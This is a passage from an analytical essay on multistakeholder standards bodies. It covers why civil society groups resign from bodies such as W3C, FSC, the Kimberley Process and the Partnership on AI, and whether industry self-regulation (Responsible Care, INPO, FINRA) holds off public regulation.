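| Factory owners' campaign | Owners, under pressure from brands | Brands bound, owners and government not | Government backed the owners | Undermining |
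| WHATWG | Browser makers | None | Governments stayed out | Displacement |
| Advertisers' opt-out scheme | Advertising companies and websites | None | US officials encouraged Do Not Track but did not require it | Displacement of a draft |

Control over implementation matters most in the two W3C cases. Four companies could make a version of the DOM irrelevant by leaving it out of their browsers. With Do Not Track, browser makers controlled whether the signal was sent, but advertisers controlled the response, so support from Microsoft and others was not enough. In both cases, the firms that had to act could refuse and lose little.

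A factory owner who ignored the Accord could lose more than 200 customers, and a brand that ignored it could face arbitration. But the contract did not bind the BGMEA or the government, which had not signed it and together could threaten the Accord's ability to operate in the country. The unions lost their half of the votes over inspections even though the contract still bound the brands.

Both buyers and governments can favour one side. Some buyers insist on FSC certification, and the Bangladeshi government weakened a multistakeholder programme by siding with factory owners. US officials publicly supported Do Not Track, but advertisers could still ignore the signal because no law required them to obey it. California later required businesses to honour a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, which shows that the technology was not the obstacle.

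Donaghey and Reinecke add that levelling up probably requires a robust programme that includes labour, as well as strong public scrutiny of the rival programme. The Rana Plaza collapse drew that scrutiny, and anyone could compare the two programmes' published inspection reports. The Alliance might have had little reason to improve if the Accord had been obscure. By contrast, most web users had no reason to take sides in a dispute about the DOM.

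These conditions are hard to separate with so few cases. W3C lacked both control over implementation and binding commitments in each of its disputes, so the lack of either could explain the outcome. The garment case offers somewhat better evidence, because the binding commitments remained in force when the government turned against the programme. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reports that the agreement for Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026 and that the parties are preparing to negotiate its renewal. In earlier negotiations, according to IndustriALL, some brands stalled and others left.

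## What does a standards body lose when civil society leaves?

A member who dislikes where a standards body is heading can argue for change from inside or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice gets much of its force from the possibility of exit, because the people in charge have more reason to listen to a member they might lose. But a member who resigns can no longer speak in the meetings or use the threat of leaving.

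Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so managers no longer heard from the people most likely to complain, and public money helped cover the lost income. A standards body can end up in a similar position. The most demanding NGOs have the most reason to leave, and a body like FSC loses very little income when they do, because most of its money comes from certified companies.

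Unlike a railway customer, an NGO can't escape the problem by leaving. Hirschman made this point about parents who move a child from a state school to a private one but still live among people the state schools educate. An NGO that resigns from a forest scheme still cares about the forests, so it usually goes on criticising from outside.

Successful threats to leave are hard to find because the member stays and nobody announces anything. The recorded exits are mostly cases where members had already tried and failed to change the body from within, so they probably understate the leverage that members get from being able to leave.

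### When the other side can leave too

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued with W3C for four years before resigning. In 2013 W3C began work on Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets browsers work with the software that stops people copying films (digital rights management, or DRM). EFF objected formally, then offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members promised not to use the laws against bypassing DRM unless they also had another legal claim. A studio could still have sued someone who sold pirated films, because that infringes copyright, but not a researcher who bypassed DRM only to look for security flaws.

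W3C's leaders turned this down and proposed a discussion group with no binding powers. In July 2017 W3C's director overruled the members' objections, and EFF (2017) appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the promise to its members. *EFF Resigns From W3C* (Tsai, 2017) quotes EFF's representative, Cory Doctorow, who called it the first appeal in W3C's history and reported that 58.4 per cent voted to publish. W3C published the standard that September, and EFF resigned the same day.

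Doctorow also wrote that W3C's executives had repeatedly said they did not expect DRM's supporters to compromise. If so, the executives had to consider what each side might do if it lost. Browser makers had already founded WHATWG after W3C's members voted against them in 2004, and they could have taken the video standard elsewhere too. If EFF left, W3C would lose EFF's arguments and reputation but no browser, so EFF's threat to leave had little influence against opponents who could take the standard's users with them. EFF resigned too late to affect the vote, and it was no longer a member when W3C handed HTML to WHATWG in 2019.

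### How an exit changes the count

Critics who resign also take their votes with them. Suppose a body has 100 members with equal votes, of whom 60 support a new rule and 40 oppose it. If 15 of the opponents resign, support rises from 60 per cent to 71 per cent (60 out of 85).

| Decision rule | All 100 members present | After 15 opponents resign |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes with 60% | Passes with 71% |
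| Two thirds | Fails with 60% | Passes with 71% |
| Consensus | Fails because 40 object | Fails because 25 object |

Under a simple majority, the opponents had already lost, so leaving doesn't change the result. Under a two-thirds rule, their resignation allows the proposal they opposed to pass. Under consensus, a single objector may be enough to block a text, so an exit lets the others adopt it only if all the objectors leave.

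In 2015, after 16 months of talks on facial recognition, all nine privacy and consumer advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, ran the talks. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the aim was a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct for companies. *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015), published by EFF, gives the advocates' reasons for leaving. They had asked when a company should need someone's permission to identify them by their face. Industry representatives would not agree even to the advocates' minimum proposal, that a person should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them by name.

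Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed companies' lack of incentive to accept anything that might restrict their business. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University's law school, another of the nine, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already asked customers before turning facial recognition on, partly because of state laws. Their trade associations were therefore defending a weaker rule than many of their members already followed.

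NetChoice, an e-commerce association, said it hoped the advocates would return but that their absence "won't stop us". In the same statement, which Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) reproduces, it said it expected agreement on transparency, notice, data security and some user control over sharing facial data. The talks resumed six weeks later and ended in June 2016 with three pages of recommended practices. These practices, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *NTIA Multistakeholder Group Reaches Consensus on Best Practices*, cover much the same topics as NetChoice's list.

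The advocates had not been able to win a consent rule before they left, so they probably didn't lose one by leaving, but they may have lost some more detailed provisions. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) criticizes the final text for only "encouraging" companies to give people control over sharing, and only when the data went to unaffiliated companies that did not already have it. The text did not define "control" or encourage companies to let people correct or delete their facial data. Advocates who stayed could have pressed for a definition or a right to deletion, though a group that had refused the minimum on consent might have refused these as well.

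### Greenpeace and the environmental chamber

FSC prevents part of this shift in votes by giving each of its three chambers a third of the vote. When Greenpeace International, one of FSC's founders, decided in March 2018 not to renew its membership, the environmental chamber kept its third and companies gained no voting share.

Resignations can still change the balance inside a chamber. Leaving aside FSC's split between North and South, suppose the environmental chamber has 20 members with equal votes, and 12 of them oppose a motion that everyone in the other two chambers supports. The motion has 80 per cent of the total vote but fails because it lacks a majority in the environmental chamber. If five of the 12 opponents resign, that chamber votes 8 to 7 in favour and the motion passes. Companies gain no votes, but the remaining environmental members are easier for them to persuade.

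Greenpeace limited this effect by letting its national branches decide whether to stay when Greenpeace International left. FSC (2018) named the branches in Canada, the United States and New Zealand as examples of continuing members. Greenpeace Canada (2018) attributed the international exit partly to uneven implementation across countries. It stayed because it thought FSC could help protect Indigenous rights and woodland caribou in Canada.

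The exit was also a public signal of a problem with the label, and news of a founder's departure reaches buyers who would never read a forestry standard. According to ABC News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018), Greenpeace International said that FSC had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction". FSC denied that it allowed deforestation and said its core purpose was responsible forest management, which includes harvesting. The trade journal TTJ reported that Greenpeace also made a specific demand, that a credible scheme publish maps of the areas that supply its wood, together with the assessment reports, so that outsiders could check them.

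Greenpeace advised companies to use less new fibre and, where they still needed some, to prefer products made entirely from FSC-certified wood and make further checks of their own. Greenpeace International also ruled out joining any other timber scheme. Companies that followed this advice would have kept asking for FSC, so the exit could damage FSC's reputation without reducing sales of FSC-certified wood. Greenpeace did not call for a boycott, which would have hurt FSC more but might have sent buyers to industry labels that Greenpeace liked even less.

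Critics who remained engaged with FSC could use Greenpeace International's departure as evidence. Earthsight's open letter, *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform*, cites that exit and the exit of Fern, a forest campaign group, in arguing that the timber industry had drowned out environmental voices. But the departures did not give these critics enough leverage over the economic chamber, which blocked mandatory timber tracing in 2022, four years after Greenpeace International left.

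### Expertise and the Kimberley Process

Governments, the diamond trade and NGOs set up the Kimberley Process in 2003 to certify rough diamonds and stop rebel groups from using them to finance wars. Governments run the scheme and have to pass laws to join, so it isn't a voluntary standard. NGOs take part as observers without a vote, so when one resigns, the scheme loses knowledge and credibility, but the votes stay the same.

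Global Witness, which had exposed the trade in blood diamonds in 1998, left the Kimberley Process in December 2011. It accused the scheme of failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela's breaches of the rules and violence in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's army had seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners. The Kimberley Process nevertheless authorised two companies to export diamonds from Marange. Its definition of a conflict diamond covers only stones that finance rebels, so it excludes diamonds linked to killings by a government's army.

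Global Witness had protested before it left. At a meeting that June, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2011), to which it belonged, said that the scheme could not hold rule-breakers to account and that respect for the NGOs' role was eroding. A Global Witness campaigner told JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, that the group had reached "the point of diminishing returns" and would not come back. The group wanted to draw attention instead to other standards, under which companies check their own supply chains.

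*Global Witness quits Kimberley Process*, an article in Jewellery Business, quotes the president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses regretting the loss of "the most experienced and veteran NGO" in the scheme. Experience matters because campaigners can trace diamonds that officials at a meeting see only on paper. In 2016 IMPACT, a Canadian organisation that had also helped found the scheme, traced diamonds from the Central African Republic that were entering the legal trade through Cameroon despite an embargo.

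IMPACT left too, in December 2017. Both groups promised to go on working with the NGOs that stayed, so their research remained available to anyone in the scheme who wanted it. But the Kimberley Process no longer had them present when members interpreted the rules or decided whom to investigate. IMPACT's departure left only one international NGO in the scheme, according to *'Blood diamond' agreement fails consumers, says NGO* (Sanderson, 2018).

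Global Witness did not get the changes it wanted by leaving. A year later, members eased the restrictions on Zimbabwe's diamonds and failed to agree on a broader definition, as MPR News' *Restrictions on Zimbabwe diamonds eased* (2012) reported. The same meeting approved the scheme's first administrative support, but JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Approves Administrative Support, Delays Decision on Definition* (2012) describes this as a long-sought goal of reformers, so there is little reason to credit the resignation.

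Civil society groups also tried a temporary exit in 2016, when they boycotted the Kimberley Process while the United Arab Emirates held the chair, because they considered the country's trading controls lax. Hirschman regarded a boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because the people who stay away offer to come back if their demands are met. FSC's social chamber did something similar when it walked out in 2014. This stopped the voting because FSC needs a quorum from each chamber, whereas the Kimberley Process could carry on without its civil society observers. Walking out can therefore be a stronger move at FSC than resigning, because members who have resigned probably no longer count towards the quorum.

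### What the public thinks of an empty chair

Before the facial-recognition walkout, Bedoya said that if all the active consumer groups withdrew, the talks would become an "industry" process rather than a "multistakeholder" one. He was predicting a loss of input legitimacy. Survey research could test whether outsiders notice such a loss and care about it.

*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) used a survey experiment to study support for global climate policy. In this method, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same institution and compare how much each group supports it. Respondents favoured involving environmental NGOs and scientific institutions but not business. Excluding civil society reduced support. People reacted more to a decision to let NGOs in or shut them out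 than to whether NGOs normally took part.

If that carries over to standards bodies, one that loses its NGOs may fare worse than one that never had any. FSC risks a great deal of input legitimacy with every resignation, a risk that an industry-led body with no civil society seats doesn't face. The preference for scientists also suggests that a body could limit the damage by filling the empty seats with academics. This would restore some independent membership, though not necessarily anyone who speaks for the people the body's rules affect.

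However, the finding concerns exclusion, and an NGO that resigns has not been excluded. Its resignation may do more harm than exclusion because it usually comes with an accusation, or less because the body can reply, as NetChoice did, that the NGO is still welcome to take part. Climate negotiations are also far better known than most standards. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, suggests that governments could win support for ambitious climate policies by involving civil society more. Governments depend on voters for that support, whereas a private standard depends mainly on corporate buyers, insurers and regulators, whose reactions a survey of the general public does not measure.

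### Advisers have little to withhold

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020 after about a year as a member. The Partnership brings together technology companies, civil society groups and academics. In its letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had found no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership's members to agree on anything close to that.

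In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, the Partnership's director replied that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. The article also noted that the Partnership published a list of its members but rarely said which ones had contributed to a policy paper. Readers of such a paper can't tell whether a human rights group on the list helped to write it, argued against it or never saw it. The group's membership may lend the paper some credibility in all three cases, and resigning is the surest way to prevent that.

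Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had even less formal power. It was an advisory group of around 100 outside organisations that Twitter formed in 2016 (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022, *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*). On 8 December 2022, three members resigned over disagreements with the company's new owner, Elon Musk, and cited research on users' safety and wellbeing. Twitter dissolved the whole council four days later, reportedly less than an hour before its scheduled meeting with company executives (Silicon Republic, 2022). The timing does not prove that the resignations prompted the decision.

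Other council members then wrote in the *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022) that the council gave advice but made no decisions about posts or accounts and had no say over Twitter's spending. A threat to leave has almost no force against a company willing to abolish the group. Unions in the Bangladesh Accord could take a brand to arbitration, but the council's members could only protest.

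### Staying and leaving

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) makes the broadest case against relying on multistakeholder initiatives, which the non-profit had spent a decade studying. It draws on 40 initiatives that set human rights standards for companies, and concludes that this "grand experiment has failed" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*). The initiatives did not hold companies to account, protect people from abuses or give victims access to a remedy. MSI Integrity still considers them useful for learning, dialogue and building trust, and it wants governments to regulate companies more.

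That verdict covers only the protection of human rights, not how well a multistakeholder body can write a forestry rule or a web standard. It also doesn't establish what would have happened without the initiatives. Where the state does nothing, a scheme that rarely compensates victims may still be better than none. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where MSI Integrity began, hosted a series of responses called *Rethinking MSIs*. One response answered the question of whether to bury these initiatives with "not so fast", and pointed to weaknesses in national and global governance that the pandemic and Black Lives Matter had exposed. Those weaknesses are a problem for MSI Integrity's own remedy of more regulation, which requires governments that are able and willing to enforce it.

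When Global Witness resigned, the president of the World Diamond Council, the industry's association, conceded that the system was imperfect but argued for staying, saying that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", as Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) reported. He had an interest in keeping the NGOs, since their presence made the certificate more believable. IMPACT's director, by contrast, said in *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process* (2017) that the certificate gave consumers "false confidence" about where their diamonds came from. On that view, an NGO that stayed would have helped to mislead them.

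In the earlier example, a certifier is more lenient than its published threshold, and an NGO on its board makes that threshold more believable. If the NGO can get the certifier to apply the threshold in practice, users get what they were promised and the NGO should stay. If it can't, its presence only keeps users from discovering the gap, and a public resignation would help them more. Those who favor staying and those who favor leaving mostly disagree about how likely the NGO is to succeed, and an NGO that has already put years into a process may be a poor judge of that.

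The Kimberley Process comes closest to a test, because some NGOs left it and others stayed. Those that stayed spent more than eight years pushing for a broader definition of conflict diamonds. By November 2025 their wording on "systematic or widespread violence" was close to consensus, according to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), but the talks failed because "vetoes came from all sides". The coalition also complained that some participants were trying to limit its input and oversight role. The next annual meeting ended in December 2026 without agreement on the definition, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. By then the World Diamond Council was also asking for a decision.

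Neither leaving nor staying changed the definition in 15 years. The consensus requirement explains this better than anything the NGOs did, because governments that use violence near their own diamond fields can veto a definition that would cover it. It is also hard to compare the NGOs that left with those that stayed, because the two groups may have helped each other. Public criticism from Global Witness and IMPACT could have made the coalition's proposals look moderate, and the coalition could tell both organizations what was happening inside.

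Whether it makes sense for a group to leave also depends on what it can do elsewhere. Access Now said it wanted to focus on banning facial recognition because more governments were open to a ban. EFF planned to keep suing the US government over the DRM laws, and Global Witness called on governments to require supply-chain checks by law. The Consumer Federation of America thought one merit of the facial-recognition text, which companies had finished without the group, was that its weakness helped make the case for legislation.

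## Do industry standards hold off public regulation?

Companies that write weak standards usually hope to make legislation less likely. Economists call this preemption. The industry restrains itself so that legislators, or the people who would lobby them, no longer think a law is worth the effort.

### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

People who want a law have to find one another, raise money, learn the subject and argue against companies that already employ lobbyists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) bases its model of preemption on these difficulties. In the model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to enter politics. If it does, both sides lobby over what the law will require.

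A simplified version needs only three quantities besides the companies' voluntary cut in pollution, v. B(x) is the value to the public of a cut of size x, m is the cut that a law would require, and K is the cost of campaigning for that law. The public campaigns only if

B(m) − B(v) > K

Companies that want to prevent a campaign choose the smallest v at which the law's extra benefit no longer exceeds its cost to campaigners.

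Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of pollution cut is worth $1 million to the public, that a law would require a cut of 10 units, and that campaigning for the law would cost the public $3 million. If companies do nothing, the public gains a net $7 million by campaigning. If they voluntarily cut 7 units, the law would add only 3 more, worth exactly what the campaign costs, so the public has nothing to gain by campaigning. Suppose also that each unit cut costs the industry $0.8 million and that fighting the law would cost it another $1 million. The voluntary cut costs the industry $5.6 million, while fighting the law and then complying with it would cost $9 million.

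In the preemption model, companies discourage the public from campaigning by making it better off. The public benefits from the voluntary cut whether or not it campaigns, so it has less to gain from campaigning. Companies usually keep out a rival by making entry unprofitable. For example, an established manufacturer might build so much capacity that any newcomer would lose money.

The threat has to be credible. If campaigning cost $12 million in the example, the public would never campaign, and companies would cut nothing. If it cost $1 million, companies would have to cut 9 units. Groups that make campaigning cheaper can therefore get companies to make cuts without running a campaign. Critics of a standards body may also gain influence over companies by building their own capacity to lobby, even after resigning their seats.

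Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases when membership grew. That fits the model, but the companies may have been responding to pressure from the groups' members as customers, neighbours or employees.

### When preemption leaves people worse off

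In the example, the public ends up with a net benefit of $7 million either way, and the industry saves $3.4 million. Nobody loses, because neither side spends money on a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues establish conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

People may overestimate what companies have done. If the public believes that the industry has cut 7 units when it has cut only 3, the public still doesn't push for regulation, but its benefit is $3 million instead of $7 million. A voluntary programme can thus be better at holding off regulation than at changing what companies do. An independent audit that people have reason to trust would help them judge the cuts more accurately.

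The threat may also fade. Suppose campaign groups disband once the industry has cut 7 units, and starting again would cost $8 million. Companies can then go back to a cut of 2 units without provoking a new campaign. A law would have stayed in force until repealed, whereas a voluntary programme needs continuing pressure.

A law may also protect people who don't campaign for it. Suppose it would bring $4 million of benefits to such people living beside the plants, and that the voluntary programme leaves them out. If the programme replaces the law, the campaigners are no worse off, but the neighbours lose more than the industry saves. Lerner and Tirole's model of certifiers also omits people who are affected but take no part.

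*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays, since a regulator who expects companies to act has a reason to wait. Where no regulator is active, companies self-regulate to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists and hurts companies. Where a regulator is active, companies self-regulate to forestall public rules, which benefits companies and hurts activists.

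### What voters, activists and officials think of a voluntary programme

The theory assumes that people want less regulation once companies have restrained themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups who demand environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. The study of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of people in government.

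The treatments were voluntary environmental programmes in which companies promised to limit some harmful practice. Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is more surprising, because they have more reason than most voters to know how little a modest programme may achieve.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If a programme leaves out some of the worst polluters, people have an obvious reason to want a law, so an association that hopes to prevent one has to recruit its reluctant members. It can do so by making the programme less demanding. An industry therefore has a political motive, apart from sales, to found a standard that all its companies can meet when a stricter one already covers a few of them.

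These experiments measure what people say they want shortly after learning about a programme. Outside a survey, campaigners would attack a weak programme, as they did the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and journalists might report that companies had broken their promises. Officials' survey answers are also not binding. Even a lasting fall in support for a law would prevent it only if it influenced legislators. The results therefore support one part of the theory, that voluntary programmes reduce demand for regulation, but provide little evidence of how many laws such programmes have prevented.

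In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that hearing that companies had changed their practices could increase people's support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect depended on their political orientation. They had considered that people who hear such news might conclude that the problem is being dealt with, or might realise for the first time that it needs a law.

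Much of the disagreement may arise because the two papers concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues looked at demand for rules far stricter than the companies' own programme, while Dana and Nadler looked at laws that would require what the companies had already announced. An announcement could make a matching law look practical and a stricter one look unnecessary. If so, an industry standard would tend to determine how strict a future law is without preventing it, and companies that already met the standard might welcome a law that made their competitors meet it too.

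### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry's trade association adopted it in 1988. Its members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to people near their plants. In its early years the American programme had no independent audits, and members that ignored the codes faced no explicit penalty.

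King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other American chemical companies, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. Members did not improve faster than the others after the programme began, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to other members.

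Two later papers from 2013 by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger suggest that the effect of membership depends on the kind of harm. One found that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants owned by non-members. The other found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, so managers have reason to adopt a code that helps prevent one. They have less reason to cut routine emissions, because most of the damage falls on other people.

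The American association later required members to have outside certification, which addressed part of the criticism. King and Lenox's finding therefore applies to Responsible Care when it had no sanctions, not to every later version.

Responsible Care did not hold off legislation for long. In 1990 Congress ordered new federal rules on preventing chemical accidents. Regulation took longer after the attacks of September 2001 raised fears that terrorists might target chemical plants. The association added a security code in 2002, and Congress did not authorise federal security rules for the plants until 2006. Preemption theory would predict this delay, but ordinary lobbying could also have caused it.

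### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The American nuclear industry had a stronger motive to control its members. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, power companies realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Joseph Rees titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

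Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant, observe how people work and grade the plant. INPO then shows the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting, so each knows whose plant is doing badly. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. An executive who might ignore a trade association's advice has more trouble ignoring his peers, who could lose their own plants because of problems at his.

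Rees nevertheless traces much of INPO's influence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how badily its managers had failed, and the company's top executives left. INPO knew more about the plant's daily work than most outsiders, but its advice had little force until the NRC's order stopped the plant from earning money.

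Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC was tightening its own requirements over the same years. Every operator also belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

INPO's methods also depend on secrecy, because operators speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group that had asked for them. The regulator could thus check on the industry using reports that people living near a plant could not see. A body like INPO may deserve acceptance for its results, but outsiders have to rely on the regulator to tell them whether those results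 are good.

### Promises that companies keep

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested the regulator's role on a larger scale. From 1993 to 2003, it followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, to see which of these plants did better afterwards.

Plants were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep theirs, which suggests that self-regulation may not reform the worst companies.

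That last result complicates the case for preemption. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a threat makes companies restrain themselves, and the public can see how much they have done. Short and Toffel studied whether companies do what they promise. A specific threat may lead companies to make promises, but some will make them only to escape the threat. Inspections continue after the promise and show which companies have kept it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

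Supervision can fail when companies may choose their supervisor, as it did with American investment banks. From 2004, the largest banks could choose to have the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, supervise their whole group. In return, they could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme later that month, saying the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the banks' freedom to leave, but critics also blamed the SEC's weak supervision.

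### FINRA and compulsory self-regulation

American stockbrokers have far less freedom to leave. The law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the reported model for SAFA. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. FINRA (2026) describes itself as a not-for-profit organisation that the SEC oversees, and it also examines firms, registers their staff and enforces federal securities laws. It can fine, suspend or expel a member.

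The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes before they take effect, and a firm that FINRA has disciplined can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's rules are therefore one way for the government to regulate, not a voluntary standard, even though a private body writes them. The industry pays most of the cost.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
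| Who belongs | Members of the trade association | Every nuclear operator | Nearly every brokerage firm dealing with the public |
| Consequences for a poor performer | No explicit penalty | Pressure from other operators, higher premiums, possible action by the NRC | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Public supervisor | None for the programme itself | The NRC regulates the same plants | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
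| Who governs it | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators | A board with more public than industry governors |

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the chief executive has one seat, industry governors have 10 and public governors have the rest, which comes to 11 to 14. On a 22-member board, public governors outnumber industry governors by one but hold only half the seats, so they need a vote from the chief executive or an industry governor to pass a measure.

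### How brokers lost their majority

Public governors outnumber industry governors because of a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In the early 1990s NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers earned the spread, the difference between their buying and selling prices for a share, and quoted those prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz, two finance professors, reported in 1994 that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares began to use odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by almost half.

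In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq properly and that dealers had unduly influenced its regulatory work. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), the settlement contained 14 undertakings. One required NASD to have substantial independent representation of the public and people from outside the industry. Another protected an internal audit department that reported to a committee with a majority of such members.

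NASD had compulsory membership, real penalties and a public supervisor, all of which Responsible Care lacked, but the industry still used its influence over the regulator. Two academics with price data noticed what the regulator had missed or tolerated. Compulsory self-regulation therefore also needs people inside it who do not work for the industry, and published data that outsiders can check.

### The proposal for an industry majority

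On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones on its board, reversing the current balance. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. Bureaucracy Times reported that public governors would hold between 41.7 and 47.4 per cent of the seats other than the chief executive's.

| | Industry seats | Public seats | Chief executive | Total |
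|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest current board | 10 | 11 | 1 | 22 |
| Largest current board | 10 | 14 | 1 | 25 |
| Smallest proposed board | 7 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Largest proposed board | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |

The chief executive's vote could offset an industry lead of one seat over the public governors, but not a lead of two. On the largest proposed board, the chief executive and the public governors could together tie the industry 10 to 10. On the smallest, the industry would win 7 to 6 even if the chief executive sided with the public governors.

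The industry could also have a majority on the committees for executive matters, finance, nominations and regulatory policy. The nominations committee may matter most, because influence over who becomes a public governor can affect how independent those governors are. The audit committee would keep its public majority and a public chair. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

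FINRA argues that the new structure would be more efficient, include firms with a wider range of sizes and business models, and make better use of industry expertise. It also points out that NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict behind the 1996 case. Professional staff now decide on enforcement, independent panels judge cases, and the SEC still supervises the whole system.

The sale of Nasdaq weakens the case for keeping the 1996 rule unchanged, because FINRA no longer has its own market whose reputation it might protect. But brokerage firms still have an interest in cheap and lenient regulation, and a board can pursue that by setting the budget or deciding which rules to review, without interfering in any enforcement case. The SEC's supervision is also less reassuring than it sounds, since the SEC was already supervising NASD before the scandal. FINRA needs two decisions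 from the SEC, one on the rule change and one on a separate application for relief from the undertaking on its board and committees.

Courts have questioned how much power a private regulator may hold. When FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, through a fast-track process, the firm argued that only the government could exercise that power. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed on part of this claim, and barred FINRA from expelling the firm, its most severe penalty, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling left the rest of FINRA's work in place.

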